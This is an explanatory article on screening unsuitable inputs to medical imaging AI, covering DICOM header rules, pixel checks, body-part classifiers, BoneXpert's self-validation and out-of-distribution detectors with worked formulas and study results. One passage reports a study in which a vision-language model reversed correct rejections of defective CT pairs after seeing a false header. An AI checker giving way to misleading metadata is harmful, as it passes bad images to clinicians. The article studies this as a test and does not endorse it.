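The software then compares the header with the product's stated inputs. For an adult chest model, the modality should be X-ray, the body part chest, the view frontal and the patient's age at least 18. This check stops unsuitable images with accurate labels, such as a knee film recorded as a knee. It misses images with wrong labels and cannot check an empty field.

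*DICOM PS3.3 2016c* (2016), part of the imaging standard published by the American trade association NEMA, requires every series to include its modality. But for one common type of digital X-ray, NEMA's *C.8 Modality Specific Modules* allows the body-part and view fields to be blank. In *A deep learning approach for projection and body-side classification in musculoskeletal radiographs*, 28.4% of 2,335 X-rays had no projection (the direction the X-ray was taken from) in the header. A check that required this field would have rejected all of those X-rays, and allowing blanks would have let in X-rays taken from any direction.

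A single CT examination can contain a localizer, the main slices and several reprocessed versions of those slices. The header often does not distinguish these clearly, so people still have to help select the right series, according to *A Multi-Model, Pixel-Native Framework for Automated Computed Tomography Series Labeling and Characterization*.

### The pixels

A blank frame can have a perfect header, but a short calculation exposes it. For $N$ pixels with values $x_i$ and mean $\bar{x}$, the variance is

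$$s^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The variance of an image's pixel values is zero if every pixel is the same. A test for exactly zero would miss a failed exposure that still has a white "L" marker in one corner. If black is 0, white is 1 and the marker covers 1% of an otherwise black frame, the variance is 0.0099. Leaving out the brightest and darkest 2% of pixels removes the marker and brings the variance back to zero.

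A second check tests whether the image's brightness values fall within the expected range. Many X-ray files store brightness as a number from 0 to 4,095, while ordinary picture files usually use 0 to 255. If a program expects the smaller range and divides by 255, white becomes about 16 instead of 1. A viewer that adjusts brightness automatically may still show a normal picture, but the model receives values far outside its training range. A range check catches this mistake, but it misses a film with black and white swapped because those values stay within the range.

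Size checks are just as simple. Cook and colleagues traced repeated failures of a program that outlines arteries in the head and neck to a new type of CT scanner, which often produced larger images and thinner slices. Failed runs often lasted more than an hour, while a specialist typically needed 44 minutes to do the work without the program. They changed the routing rules to exclude images larger than 512 by 512 pixels and slices thinner than 0.5 mm, although staff still overrode the rules for a few excluded series.

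A knee film passes all of these checks, because its pixels vary as much as a chest film's and its size and range are normal.

### Classifiers for body part and view

To catch a knee film labelled as a chest film, software has to identify the body part from the picture. Developers train a separate classifier for this and compare its output with the header. Rajkomar, Lingam and colleagues (2016), in *High-Throughput Classification of Radiographs Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, described an early classifier that separated frontal from lateral chest films. They had fewer than 2,000 labelled films, but the classifier was right on all 1,377 test images and processed 38 images a second. Telling these views apart is much easier than finding a collapsed lung, which helps to explain why so few films were enough.

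Mitsuyama and colleagues used far more images to build two classifiers. One sorts X-rays into seven classes: head, neck, chest, incomplete chest, abdomen, pelvis and extremities. An incomplete chest film cuts off part of a lung. The other classifier gives the projection and rotation of a chest film. The main cost is in preparing the data, because radiologists had to check the hospitals' labels by hand. The researchers tested each classifier on images from institutions that had supplied none of its training data:

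| Classifier | Images for development | Outside test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body part | 297,846 from institution A | 91,490 from institution B | 98.5% |
| Body part | 297,846 from institution A | 40,005 arm and hand X-rays from MURA, a public collection | 98.6% |
| Projection | 376,218 from two public collections | 87,510 from institution A | 98.5% |
| Rotation | 376,218 from two public collections | 87,510 from institution A | Over 99.9% |

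The researchers rotated the films themselves, so the last row covers exact quarter and half turns. The paper's discussion gives 99.3% for rotation and doesn't explain why this differs from the table. Either figure suggests that such a classifier could catch upside-down images like those that misled 16Bit Bone Age.

The paper also reports an average accuracy of 99.6% for body parts at institution B, based on the same errors as the 98.5%. This is the average over seven yes-or-no decisions, such as "chest or not chest". A pelvis misclassified as a limb makes only two of the seven decisions wrong, so an error rate of 1.5% becomes 2 × 1.5% / 7, or about 0.4%. For a hospital with a chest model, the relevant figure is the accuracy of the chest decision alone, which was 99.8%.

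The projection classifier made some of its errors on patients with unusual anatomy. It sometimes mistook a back-to-front film with a large heart for a front-to-back one, or a film of a strongly curved spine for a lateral view. The paper gives examples but no rates. If such errors are common, an automatic check would reject films of people with heart or spine disease more often than films of other people, much as automatic checks on retinal images reject those of people with cataracts.

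False warnings are another reason not to reject images automatically. If 20 films in 1,000 have the wrong body-part label and the classifier errs on 1.5% of the other 980, it will flag nearly all 20 wrong labels but also about 15 correct ones. Mitsuyama and colleagues propose building their classifiers into the hospital archive, where staff would review each warning.

The body-part classifier has only seven classes, all of them body parts, so it has to assign a black frame, a flower or an MRI slice to one of them. Its training images also came almost entirely from adults. *DICOM Imaging Router* (2021) partly addresses these problems with five classes: abdomen, adult chest, child's chest, spine and others. Its developers used 16,093 images that they had sorted by hand, but all were X-rays, so the "others" class may not work for an MRI slice or a photograph.

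### A vision-language model as the checker

A hospital could instead ask a vision-language model whether an image is suitable. Avelar tested nine models on this task, using pairs of CT series from an American lung-screening trial. Both series in a pair should cover the same length of the chest. Avelar removed slices from some series and asked each model to accept or reject the pair. Claude Haiku 5.5 detected nearly all the defects from the image alone, but in the main display format it also rejected 55% of the intact pairs.

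Avelar then added a false header that listed the defective pairs as complete. Haiku accepted only 2% of the defective pairs it had previously refused when the header came with the image, but 91% when the header came after its answer. The numbers in the header seem to have caused these reversals, because just asking the models to confirm their decision reversed none of 1,072 correct refusals. An instruction to trust the image if it disagreed with the header cut the reversals to 9% or less.

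The order therefore matters if an AI agent judges an image and then looks up its archive record. Avelar chose the task of checking coverage because slice positions give an exact answer, and does not recommend vision-language models for it. A simple program that compared the extent and brightness of the two series, and rejected pairs that differed by more than 3%, missed only 1 of 360 artificially defective views.

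### BoneXpert's checks on its own measurement

BoneXpert, a bone-age program in use at more than 200 hospitals, must find the bones of the hand before it can measure them. If it cannot find enough of them, it gives no result. *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination* describes the third version. One of the paper's five authors works for Visiana, the company that makes the program, and three others re-read the disputed images. The program works through these steps:

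1. It outlines 21 bones in the fingers, palm and forearm, and drops any bone whose shape or density does not fit its model of a normal one.
2. It estimates an age from each bone, and drops any bone that differs too much from the average. The limit is 2.4 years for bone ages above seven and falls steadily to 1.2 years at birth.
3. If fewer than eight bones remain, it rejects the image as "hand not found".
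4. It measures how steep the edges of three palm bones are. Ordinary films score 5 to 6.5. The program rejects an image below 4 as too blurred and above 13 as too sharp, which happens when other software has exaggerated the edges.
5. In a nearly mature hand, it rejects the image if it had to drop the radius, because only that forearm bone still changes until the end of growth.

If one finger bone looks 13 years old and the average is 10, step 2 drops that bone, but the other 20 can still give a result. An image of an elbow or a flower should fail at step 3. A network like 16Bit Bone Age calculates one age from the whole image and has no intermediate result that could fail in this way.

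The paper reports that BoneXpert rejects X-rays of shoulders and chests, as well as hand X-rays with black and white swapped, and that readers can confirm this online. It does not report how many such images the program has rejected or accepted. Its main figure, a 0.4% rejection rate on hand X-rays, does not measure how reliably the program rejects other images.

The 0.4% also covers only step 3, which rejected 59 of 14,036 images. Another 80 were rejected because they were too sharp and 4 because they lacked a usable radius, for a total of 143, or 1.0%. The developers note that hospitals can avoid the sharpness rejections by adjusting their image processing. They had trained the bone-age model on the same images, so results from other groups are better evidence.

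*A comprehensive validation study of the latest version of BoneXpert* (Maratova, Zemkova and colleagues, 2023) tested the software at a Czech hospital. *Comparison of bone age assessment using manual Greulich and Pyle method* (Minty, Mahomed and colleagues, 2025) used images from three South African hospitals. *Deeplasia* compared BoneXpert with a rival network on children whose bones develop abnormally.

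| Study | Hand X-rays | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' paper, all reasons | 14,036 | 143 (1.0%) |
| Maratova and colleagues, abnormal bones excluded | About 1,290 | 8 (0.6%) |
| Minty and colleagues | 260 | 6 (2.3%) |
| *Deeplasia*, abnormal bones only | 702 | 18 (2.6%) |

The rejections look reasonable. The problems with the six images rejected in South Africa included bent fingers, objects lying over the bones and a film that showed only the wrist. In the last study, the rival network's average error was 9.4 months on the 18 images that BoneXpert rejected and 5.9 months on the rest, so the rejected images were harder to read.

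The evidence on the accepted images is mixed. BoneXpert's developers re-read 121 images on which it disagreed strongly with the original human rating, and found that it was wrong by more than 1.5 years on only 6 of the 8,250 images it had accepted in that collection. Minty and colleagues sent 31 disputed images to an outside reader. Their published list shows that BoneXpert's estimate was more than 1.5 years higher than this reader's on 18 images, or 7% of those it had accepted.

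The self-check could not have caught this kind of error because step 2 compares each bone only with the others in the same hand. If all of them look too old, they match and pass. The error may not come entirely from the program, because the human readers also considered the small wrist bones, which BoneXpert leaves out of its main result. Separately, Minty and colleagues are concerned that the program rejected only 2 of 22 images with other abnormalities, such as fused wrist bones or an old fracture. A radiologist may still need to check for disease in an image that is valid for measuring age.

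Some CT software has a similar built-in check. Before measuring muscle and fat, the programs in *Longitudinal evaluation of intra-patient changes in computed tomography-based body composition measures* estimate which parts of the body a series covers and test whether that coverage is enough.

### Five inputs through the whole chain

The table shows what happens to five invalid inputs to a model for frontal chest X-rays of adults. The last column assumes that the model's software must outline two lungs and a heart before reporting a finding.

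| Input | Header | Pixels | Body-part and view classifier | Built-in check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image with a normal chest header | Passes | **Stopped**, no variation | Unpredictable | Stopped |
| Knee film labelled as chest | Passes | Passes | **Stopped** as a limb | Stopped |
| Lateral chest film | **Stopped** if the view tag is right | Passes | **Stopped** if the tag is wrong | Probably stopped |
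| Child's chest film | **Stopped** if the rule includes age | Passes | Stopped only if it has a class for children | Probably passes |
| MRI slice saved as an X-ray | Passes | Stopped only if its size is unusual | Uncertain | Uncertain |

A hospital needs more than one check, as lateral films show. A header rule takes almost no computing and stops most lateral films, but it would pass the ones that Li and colleagues found tagged as front-to-back. Mitsuyama's projection classifier correctly identified whether a film was lateral for 99.8% of the outside test films, so it would probably catch nearly all of the mistagged ones.

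For the child's film, the patient's age is more useful than any of the pixel checks. If nobody checks the age, the model may give a plausible but wrong finding. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* suggests, for example, that adult software may mistake the thymus, a gland that is large in small children, for an enlarged heart. The study also found that a commercial adult product did better at ages 7 to 14 than at 2 to 6. In *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, adult software read 2,273 children's films and detected 67.2% of the abnormalities, but 42.3% of its positive results were false. Both figures improved greatly when the researchers left out enlarged hearts and children aged two or younger.

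The MRI slice is the hardest to stop. The DICOM standard defines modality by the equipment that originally acquired the data, so the modality field should still identify an MRI scanner. But if someone exports the slice as an ordinary picture and another program wraps it in a new X-ray header, that information is lost. An MRI slice usually has far fewer pixels than a chest film, but resizing removes the difference. A body-part classifier might classify a brain slice as a head and flag the mismatch with the chest label. But it could accept a front-on slice through the lungs as a chest, so catching that kind of slice calls for an out-of-distribution detector.

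### Who installs the checks

The vendor, the hospital's AI platform and the image archive can each run some of these checks. The vendor knows which images the model was trained on and can build limits on accepted images into the product. The hospital knows its own labels and scanners. A check in the archive can correct a wrong tag in one place for every program that uses the archive.

*A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* (Chatterjee, Duda and colleagues, 2024) describes a University of Pennsylvania program that looks for fatty liver on CT scans made without contrast dye. The archive selects examinations by billing code and filters out unnecessary series by their headers. The platform then examines the images to confirm that there is no dye and that the slices are uniform and of a suitable thickness. This provides a second check on examinations with the wrong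 billing code.

Unsuitable images can reach a model when each party relies on another to check for them. A vendor's manual may limit a chest product to adults, while the hospital assumes that the software enforces the limit. If the archive forwards every film with a chest tag, a child's film reaches the model without an age check. BoneXpert had a similar gap, as its previous version did not cover the youngest children and usually, but not always, rejected their images. The developers write that users were ultimately responsible for keeping such images out. The third version closed the gap by extending the range to newborns.

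Few hospitals have published counts of the images their checks stop. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, ran a commercial product on past films from two Dutch hospitals. Ambrogio, Verdon and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, ran a commercial program that looks for blood clots in the lungs on past CT scans from a London hospital trust. Only the Pennsylvania figures come from a program in live use.

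| Study | Images or scans | Stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topff and colleagues | 25,460 chest films | 356 (1.4%) | Patient's age or front-to-back projection |
| Ambrogio and colleagues | 5,042 CT scans | 61 (1.2%) | Wrong body part (27), unknown (34) |
| Chatterjee and colleagues | 2,697 CT scans | 1,706 (63%) | Slice thickness |

The London figures come closest to a count of misrouted studies. The hospital had chosen scans made under protocols that include the chest, but the program rejected 27 of them, or 0.5%, for showing the wrong body part. The true number is probably higher. When radiologists reviewed 107 randomly chosen scans that the program had marked negative, they found one that showed only the base of the lungs and judged it unsuitable for finding a clot. The 34 unexplained rejections are also a problem, because a hospital cannot correct the cause of a rejection without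 knowing what it is.

The high rejection rate in Pennsylvania mostly reflects how the hospitals make their scans, including the slice thickness they use, rather than misrouting. It also shows how often a program may produce no result. Of 3,178 examinations that seemed eligible over 60 days, 2,697 reached the platform and 991 passed its checks. Network faults then blocked some of the results, and only 784 reached the archive and the reporting software. If the worklist does not mark the other 2,394 as "not analysed", a radiologist may assume that no warning means a normal result.

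## Out-of-distribution detectors

Out-of-distribution detectors, which score how unfamiliar an image is, are more general than body-part classifiers. Most designs need no examples of unsuitable images, so in principle they can catch types that nobody expected.

### Scores from the model's own outputs

The simplest detectors reuse numbers that a classifier calculates anyway. With logits $z_1$ to $z_K$ and softmax scores $p_1$ to $p_K$, the usual choices are the *maximum softmax probability*, the *maximum logit* and the *energy*:

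$$S_{\text{prob}} = \max_k p_k \qquad S_{\text{logit}} = \max_k z_k \qquad E = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k/T}$$

$T$ is a constant that the developer chooses, here 1. A low probability, a low logit or a high energy marks an image as unfamiliar. The three scores can disagree:

| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.79 | 2 | −2.24 |
| (−8, −10, −10) | 0.79 | −8 | 7.76 |

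The maximum logit and the energy score keep the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. They can therefore flag an image whose logits are all low and pass one whose logits are all higher by the same amount, even though softmax gives both images the same probabilities.

All three scores depend on unfamiliar images producing weaker outputs, which they often don't. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a network to name the instrument in video frames from gallbladder operations. When it answered "grasper", its average probability was 79% on familiar frames and 94% on frames from operations on pigs, which showed robotic instruments it had not learned. Detectors that relied on the outputs had an average AUC of 0.34 on the pig frames, so they usually ranked familiar images as stranger than unfamiliar ones.

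A related method flags images whose scores are close to 0.5. *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* measures the *entropy* of each finding's score $p$:

$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

Entropy peaks at 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and falls towards zero as $p$ nears 0 or 1. The system rejects a film only if every finding has high entropy. On valid films, wrong predictions tended to have higher entropy than correct ones, so the method can pick out doubtful cases, but it gives little protection against invalid images. A knee film with a pneumonia score of 0.95 has an entropy of 0.20 for that finding, and a blank frame that scores 0.02 on every finding has an entropy of 0.10 for each, so the system would probably accept both.

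### Distance in feature space

Other detectors look at the features inside the network, before the last layer reduces them to a few scores. The best known uses the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of points, relative to how widely the cloud spreads in that direction. It works in four steps:

1. Developers run the training images through the finished network and record the features at one layer.
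2. They calculate the average $\mu$ of those features and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together.
3. For a new image with features $x$, the software calculates the distance $d$ from the average:

$$d^2 = (x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

4. It flags the image if $d$ is above a threshold.

Suppose a chest model has just two features, one that responds to rib-like stripes and one that responds to the outline of the lungs. Both average 10 over the training films and have a variance of 5. Both are strong in well-exposed films and weak in poor ones, which gives them a covariance of 4. For an image that differs from the average by $a$ on the first feature and $b$ on the second, the formula becomes

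$$d^2 = \frac{5a^2 - 8ab + 5b^2}{9}$$

A very clear chest film might have features (13, 13), so $a$ and $b$ are both 3 and $d^2$ is 2. A knee film might have strong stripes but no lungs, with features (13, 7), so $a$ is 3, $b$ is −3 and $d^2$ is 18. The two images are the same ordinary distance from the average, but the knee film has a combination of features that chest films almost never have. With a threshold of $d = 3$, the detector passes the chest film ($d = 1.4$) and flags the knee film ($d = 4.2$). If the features follow a bell-shaped distribution, that threshold also flags about 1% of valid films.

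Some versions calculate a separate average for each class and use the distance to the nearest one. In *FRODO*, Çallı, Murphy and colleagues (2019) treated all chest films as one group. They trained a network to find emphysema, a lung disease, on 38,353 frontal chest films. They then tested the detector on 21,176 other chest films and 14,821 unsuitable X-rays from their own hospital. The unsuitable X-rays included heads, limbs, abdomens, lateral chest films and frontal films that were very noisy or cut off much of the lungs. The detector's AUC was 0.99, compared with 0.80 for the network's maximum probability.

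The best results came from a middle layer. Çallı and colleagues suggest that this layer describes the image most fully, and that later layers keep mainly what the network needs to recognise emphysema. At a threshold that caught 99% of the unsuitable images, the detector missed only lateral chest films, and it caught 90% of those. Mitsuyama's projection classifier does better on lateral films. Many of the valid films that Çallı's detector rejected were badly framed or contained artefacts or foreign objects, so a hospital that used it might lose results more often for patients with implants than for others.

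The Mahalanobis distance can also miss images that differ from the average in directions where the training images vary widely, because it discounts differences in those directions. In the example above, an image at (19, 19) has the same $d^2$ as the knee image, 18, even though its ordinary distance from the average is three times as large.

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify skin lesions from photographs without ink marks, then tested 40 detectors on photographs with ink marks or colour charts. The AUC of a Mahalanobis detector was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles a lesion, than for black ink. Across the colour tests on skin photographs, feature-based detectors lost an average of 7.1 percentage points when the object's colour was unlike a lesion's, while output-based detectors lost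 1.5. The researchers attribute the loss to the discounting of high-variance directions in feature space, which often include those that encode colour. The missed marks also reduced classification accuracy, by 20 points for purple ink and 9 points for black ink. Removing the colour-sensitive directions before measuring the distance narrowed the gap for several methods.

### Training on outliers, and asking several networks

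Developers can also show the network unsuitable images during training and teach it to give them low scores. Wollek and colleagues call their version *in-distribution voting*. Their model already has a "no finding" output for healthy chest films, so the correct answer for an unsuitable image can be a low score on all fifteen outputs. Each output $k$ has its own threshold $t_k$, and the model accepts an image only if

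$$\sigma(z_k) \ge t_k \quad \text{for at least one } k$$

If every threshold is 0.1, a healthy chest X-ray with a "no finding" score of 0.8 passes, even if all its disease scores are 0.02. A knee X-ray that scores below 0.1 on all fifteen outputs fails. The "no finding" output makes it possible to distinguish a healthy chest from an image that isn't a chest, which a model with only disease outputs cannot do.

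*Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy and Ren, 2022) describes a detector for skin disease developed at Google. The network has separate classes for 26 common conditions and 68 rare ones, and the outlier score is the sum of the probabilities of the rare classes. Training penalises the network both for predicting the wrong condition and for classifying a rare condition as a common one. The test used 65 other rare conditions that were not in the training data. The AUC was 0.794, compared with 0.756 for a network with a single "reject" class for all rare conditions.

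An *ensemble* of separately trained networks offers another signal, because nothing in the training forces the networks to agree on unfamiliar images. For $M$ networks that give a finding scores $p_1$ to $p_M$, with average $\bar{p}$, a common measure of disagreement is

$$D = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

If two networks give pneumonia scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and $D$ is 0.69 − 0.33, or about 0.37. If both give 0.5, the average is the same but $D$ is zero, because both scores mark the film as ambiguous. Disagreement is a sign that an image is novel, so it is better suited to detecting invalid images than entropy alone. $D$ needs only the networks' outputs, so a hospital could also use it to compare a closed commercial product with its own networks.

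The networks in an ensemble have to differ enough for this to work. If they all learned the same shortcut, they will all give the same wrong answer to a knee film. Guha Roy and Ren combined networks with different pretraining and different training objectives, and this mixed ensemble was better than one made of similar networks at detecting outliers and naming common conditions. An ensemble can still fail, as Mallick's did on images of shoulders and hands.

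### Hands, arms and other X-rays sent to a chest model

Wollek and colleagues compared several of these methods on a copy of CheXNet, a widely used chest X-ray classifier. They mixed 22,433 chest films with 3,860 unsuitable X-rays from each of three public collections. IRMA covers many body parts, but they removed its chest films. MURA covers shoulders, arms and hands, and Bone Age covers children's hands. They trained the voting method on 3,088 outlier images, which were either photographs of everyday subjects, IRMA X-rays or an equal mix of the two.

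| Method | IRMA | MURA | Bone Age | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified classifier | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Maximum logit | 0.675 | 0.716 | 0.786 | 0.726 |
| Maximum energy | 0.672 | 0.712 | 0.788 | 0.724 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.973 | 0.985 | 0.988 | 0.982 |
| Voting, trained on photographs | 0.938 | 0.898 | 0.903 | 0.913 |
| Voting, trained on photographs and IRMA | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

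The AUC of 0.5 in the first row is partly a result of how the test treats the classifier. The classifier has no way to reject an image, so it accepts them all, and any rule that treats all images alike has an AUC of 0.5. The network's outputs did contain some information about whether an image was a chest film, since its largest logit was higher for a random chest film than for a random unsuitable image about 73% of the time.

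The logit and energy rows are nearly the same because, in a model that scores each finding separately, the energy score of one finding is $\log(1 + e^{z})$, which always rises with the logit $z$. Ranking images by their largest energy score therefore gives almost the same order as ranking them by their largest logit. The sigmoid also rises with the logit, so a detector that used the highest probability would do no better.

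The last row needs some caution because half of the outlier images in training came from IRMA, which is also one of the three test sets, although the images were different. The shared source cannot fully explain the result, since the method did just as well on the two collections it had not trained on. However, IRMA covers so many body parts that its training images probably included hands and arms. When the training outliers were only photographs, the average fell to 0.913, below that of the Mahalanobis detector, which needed no outliers.

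The variety of the outlier images used in training helped more than their number. A model trained on 8,179 hand X-rays as outliers detected hands perfectly but had an AUC of only 0.71 on IRMA. Training on 217,818 photographs raised the detection AUC to 0.97 or better on all three collections but lowered the average AUC for chest findings from 0.830 to 0.802. With 3,088 outliers, that average stayed between 0.824 and 0.833, so a few thousand varied images reduced it little or not at all.

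In this study and in FRODO, the chest films came from one source and the unsuitable films from others, so a detector can succeed partly by recognising a collection's resolution, borders or brightness. Çallı and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Knee X-rays from the same machine as the chest films would be a fairer test, and the AUC might be lower.

### Why an unseen disease is harder to catch

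Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, divide unfamiliar inputs into three categories:

- images unrelated to the task, such as a cat or a wrist sent to a chest model
- images of the right subject that someone took or prepared incorrectly, such as a lateral view or a blurred film
- correct images that the training data happened to leave out, such as a film showing a new disease

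One study tested detectors on frontal and lateral chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides. For the chest tests, it trained a classifier on ten conditions and held back X-rays showing enlarged hearts, nodules, masses and collapsed lungs. Each detector could learn from some sets of unfamiliar images, but the test used different sets. Half of the test images were valid, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

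Many methods worked on the first two categories of X-rays and retinal photographs. No method was significantly more accurate than chance on the unseen chest diseases across the repeated trials. The best method on average was a simple second classifier that uses the first network's features to separate valid images from unfamiliar ones. It did well partly because Cao and colleagues trained it on several kinds of unfamiliar image.

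A knee film differs from a chest film almost everywhere, so nearly every feature changes. A nodule 30 pixels wide covers less than 0.1% of a film of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, and the rest is an ordinary chest. If a network never learned about nodules, its training also did not push it to develop features for them, so a nodule may hardly change the film's position in feature space. An enlarged heart covers more of the film, but heart size also varies among healthy people.

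Results from outlier training support the same conclusion. Wollek's network, trained on 3,088 outliers, separated body parts almost perfectly, while Google's skin network, trained on 1,111 images of rare conditions, reached 0.794. More examples might help, but unlisted skin diseases don't necessarily resemble one another.

### New scanners

How well a detector recognises a change of scanner depends on which of the classifier's layers it uses. Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detectors that work without retraining the classifier. One of their three benchmarks uses small images of cells from tumours and includes cases where only the scanner changed and cases where only the tumour type changed. The table compares a Mahalanobis detector that combines all layers with one that uses only the last layer before the outputs. The final column gives the share of valid images that the all-layer detector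 flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

| What changed | AUC, all layers | AUC, last layer | AUC, maximum softmax | Valid images flagged, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner (first set) | 0.986 | 0.569 | 0.517 | 3.6% |
| Scanner (second set) | 0.998 | 0.603 | 0.550 | 0.8% |
| Tumour type (first set) | 0.715 | 0.637 | 0.602 | 84.1% |
| Tumour type (second set) | 0.738 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 86.9% |
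| Cervical cells with another stain | 1.000 | 0.935 | 0.788 | 0.0% |

The paper's text defines the last measure the other way round, as an error rate when 95% of valid images pass. But the published percentages are all multiples of 1/251, and the benchmark has 251 valid test images, so they must be shares of valid images.

The all-layer detector recognised images from new scanners almost perfectly, because a new scanner alters colour, edges and noise, which the early layers respond to. It was much weaker on images of a new tumour from the old scanner, so Gutbrod and colleagues warn that its top ranking may be misleading. The detector also had an advantage because developers tune its layer weighting on sample images that include unfamiliar ones.

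Other tests found new scanner settings hard to detect. *CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used CT scans of 2,366 people with head and neck cancer and trained networks to predict how long patients would survive or stay free of relapse. The unfamiliar scans had a different pixel size, exposure time, slice thickness or X-ray current. Across four outcomes, the average AUC was 0.50 to 0.55 for the maximum softmax probability and 0.41 to 0.45 for energy.

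A large logit indicates confidence in a classifier, but not in these networks, which estimate risk over time. The researchers' own detector adds up how far a patient's predicted risk exceeds the training average, and reached 0.56 to 0.59. It would presumably also flag patients who are simply very ill. None of the ten detectors tested measured distance in feature space, so the study does not show whether an all-layer distance would have detected the new settings.

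Other studies also found that detectors do better on large changes than on small ones. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) fits a model of which features are probable and flags improbable ones. Its detector reached an average AUC of 0.90 on medical images fairly close to the training set and a perfect score on distant ones. Outside medicine, *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) found that detectors added to an already trained classifier were close to chance on small changes to everyday photographs and reached about 0.75 on larger ones.

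### Vision-language models as detectors

Some vision-language models compare pictures with sentences instead of writing answers. One encoder turns the image into a list of numbers $v$, and another turns each candidate sentence, such as "an X-ray showing pneumonia", into a list $t_j$ of the same length. The model picks the sentence with the highest similarity $s_j$. To detect unfamiliar images, developers can apply softmax to the similarities, with a constant $\tau$, and flag images whose best score is low:

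$$s_j = \frac{v \cdot t_j}{\lVert v \rVert\,\lVert t_j \rVert} \qquad S = \max_j \frac{e^{s_j/\tau}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_m/\tau}}$$

Researchers call this *maximum concept matching*. It is the maximum softmax probability again, with sentences in place of a fixed list of findings.

Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested it on retinal photographs, lung tissue and chest X-rays, using the model that best classified each type of image. They also tried richer descriptions that mention the anatomy, the imaging technique and the disease's appearance, which GPT-4o wrote and clinicians checked. Each cell gives the AUC with plain descriptions, then with richer ones.

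| Unfamiliar images | Retina (FLAIR) | Lung tissue (QuiltNet) | Chest X-ray (UniMedCLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease not on the list | 0.539, 0.667 | 0.559, 0.630 | 0.537, 0.711 |
| Listed condition, different type of image or tissue | 0.424, 0.877 | 0.398, 0.375 | 0.759, 0.825 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.764, 0.824 | 0.519, 0.593 | 0.629, 0.351 |

With plain descriptions, all three models detected an unlisted disease at close to chance, as in Cao's benchmark. The chest model was better at detecting a CT slice in place of an X-ray. But it did worse on photographs, and the richer descriptions pushed its AUC for them well below chance. Ju and colleagues observed that some medical models put nearly all photographs into one category with high confidence. Meta CLIP, a general model, separated photographs from medical images with an AUC of 0.99, although it could not classify the medical ones.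 A developer who expects users to upload photographs might therefore use a general model to filter them out before running the medical one.

The test was small, with 300 or fewer images in each group. In the published conference reviews of Ju and colleagues' paper, one reviewer objected that the gains were not consistent across models and image types. Another objection was that most of the improvement came from better wording rather than a new way of scoring, though this objection matters less to a hospital that only wants to know whether the method works.

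### Why most flags are false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when invalid images are rare. Suppose a hospital sends 100,000 studies to a model and 500 of them are invalid. A detector catches 95% of the invalid studies and wrongly flags 5% of the valid ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Valid | 4,975 | 94,525 | 99,500 |
| Total | 5,450 | 94,550 | 100,000 |

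Only 475 of the 5,450 flags (8.7%) are correct. For half of its flags to be correct while it still catches 475 invalid studies, the detector could wrongly flag at most about 0.5% of valid studies.

AUC does not depend on how common invalid images are, so it cannot show how often a detector's alarms would be false in a hospital, where most images are valid. Published tests often have the opposite mix. In Gutbrod's tumour benchmark, the average unfamiliar set was 24 times the size of the valid one. Gutbrod and colleagues note that clinical models mostly receive familiar images, so a system with too many false alarms becomes hard to use.

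How much work 5,450 flags a year (about 15 a day) create depends on what someone has to do about each one. If the fault is a knee image in place of a chest image, a technician can check each flag in 30 seconds, which adds up to 45 hours a year. If the detector is looking for an unfamiliar disease, a radiologist has to read the whole study for each flag, and will soon stop paying attention if eleven out of twelve flags are false.

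Requiring a second detector to agree can remove many of the false alarms. If the second detector has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, both will flag 451 invalid studies and 249 valid ones, so about 64% of the joint flags are correct. This misses 24 more invalid studies than using the first detector alone. Real detectors are unlikely to be independent, because a pacemaker or a strongly curved spine may cause both to flag a valid study.

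### Where to set the threshold

The easiest way to set a threshold is to run the detector on valid images not used in training and choose an acceptable false alarm rate. For a rate of 1%, the threshold is the distance that 99% of those images stay below. This method needs no invalid images, but the hospital must test some to learn what share the detector catches. The valid images should come from the hospital's own scanners, since a threshold set on a public collection may flag every image from a different machine.

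Another approach assigns a penalty to each kind of mistake. Guha Roy and Ren assign 1 point for a wrong finding, whether on a familiar or an unfamiliar condition, 0.5 for declining to read an image that the model should have read, and 0 for a correct decision. They describe these numbers as simplifications, and used them to compare two methods over a range of thresholds.

With the same penalties, adding the detector makes the hospital's total about five times as high, not counting the model's ordinary mistakes on valid studies. Without a detector, all 500 invalid studies get a wrong finding, for a total of 500 points. With the detector, the 25 missed studies add 25 points and the 4,975 false alarms add 2,487.5, for a total of 2,512.5. At a 95% catch rate, the detector lowers the total only if it flags fewer than about 1% of valid studies.

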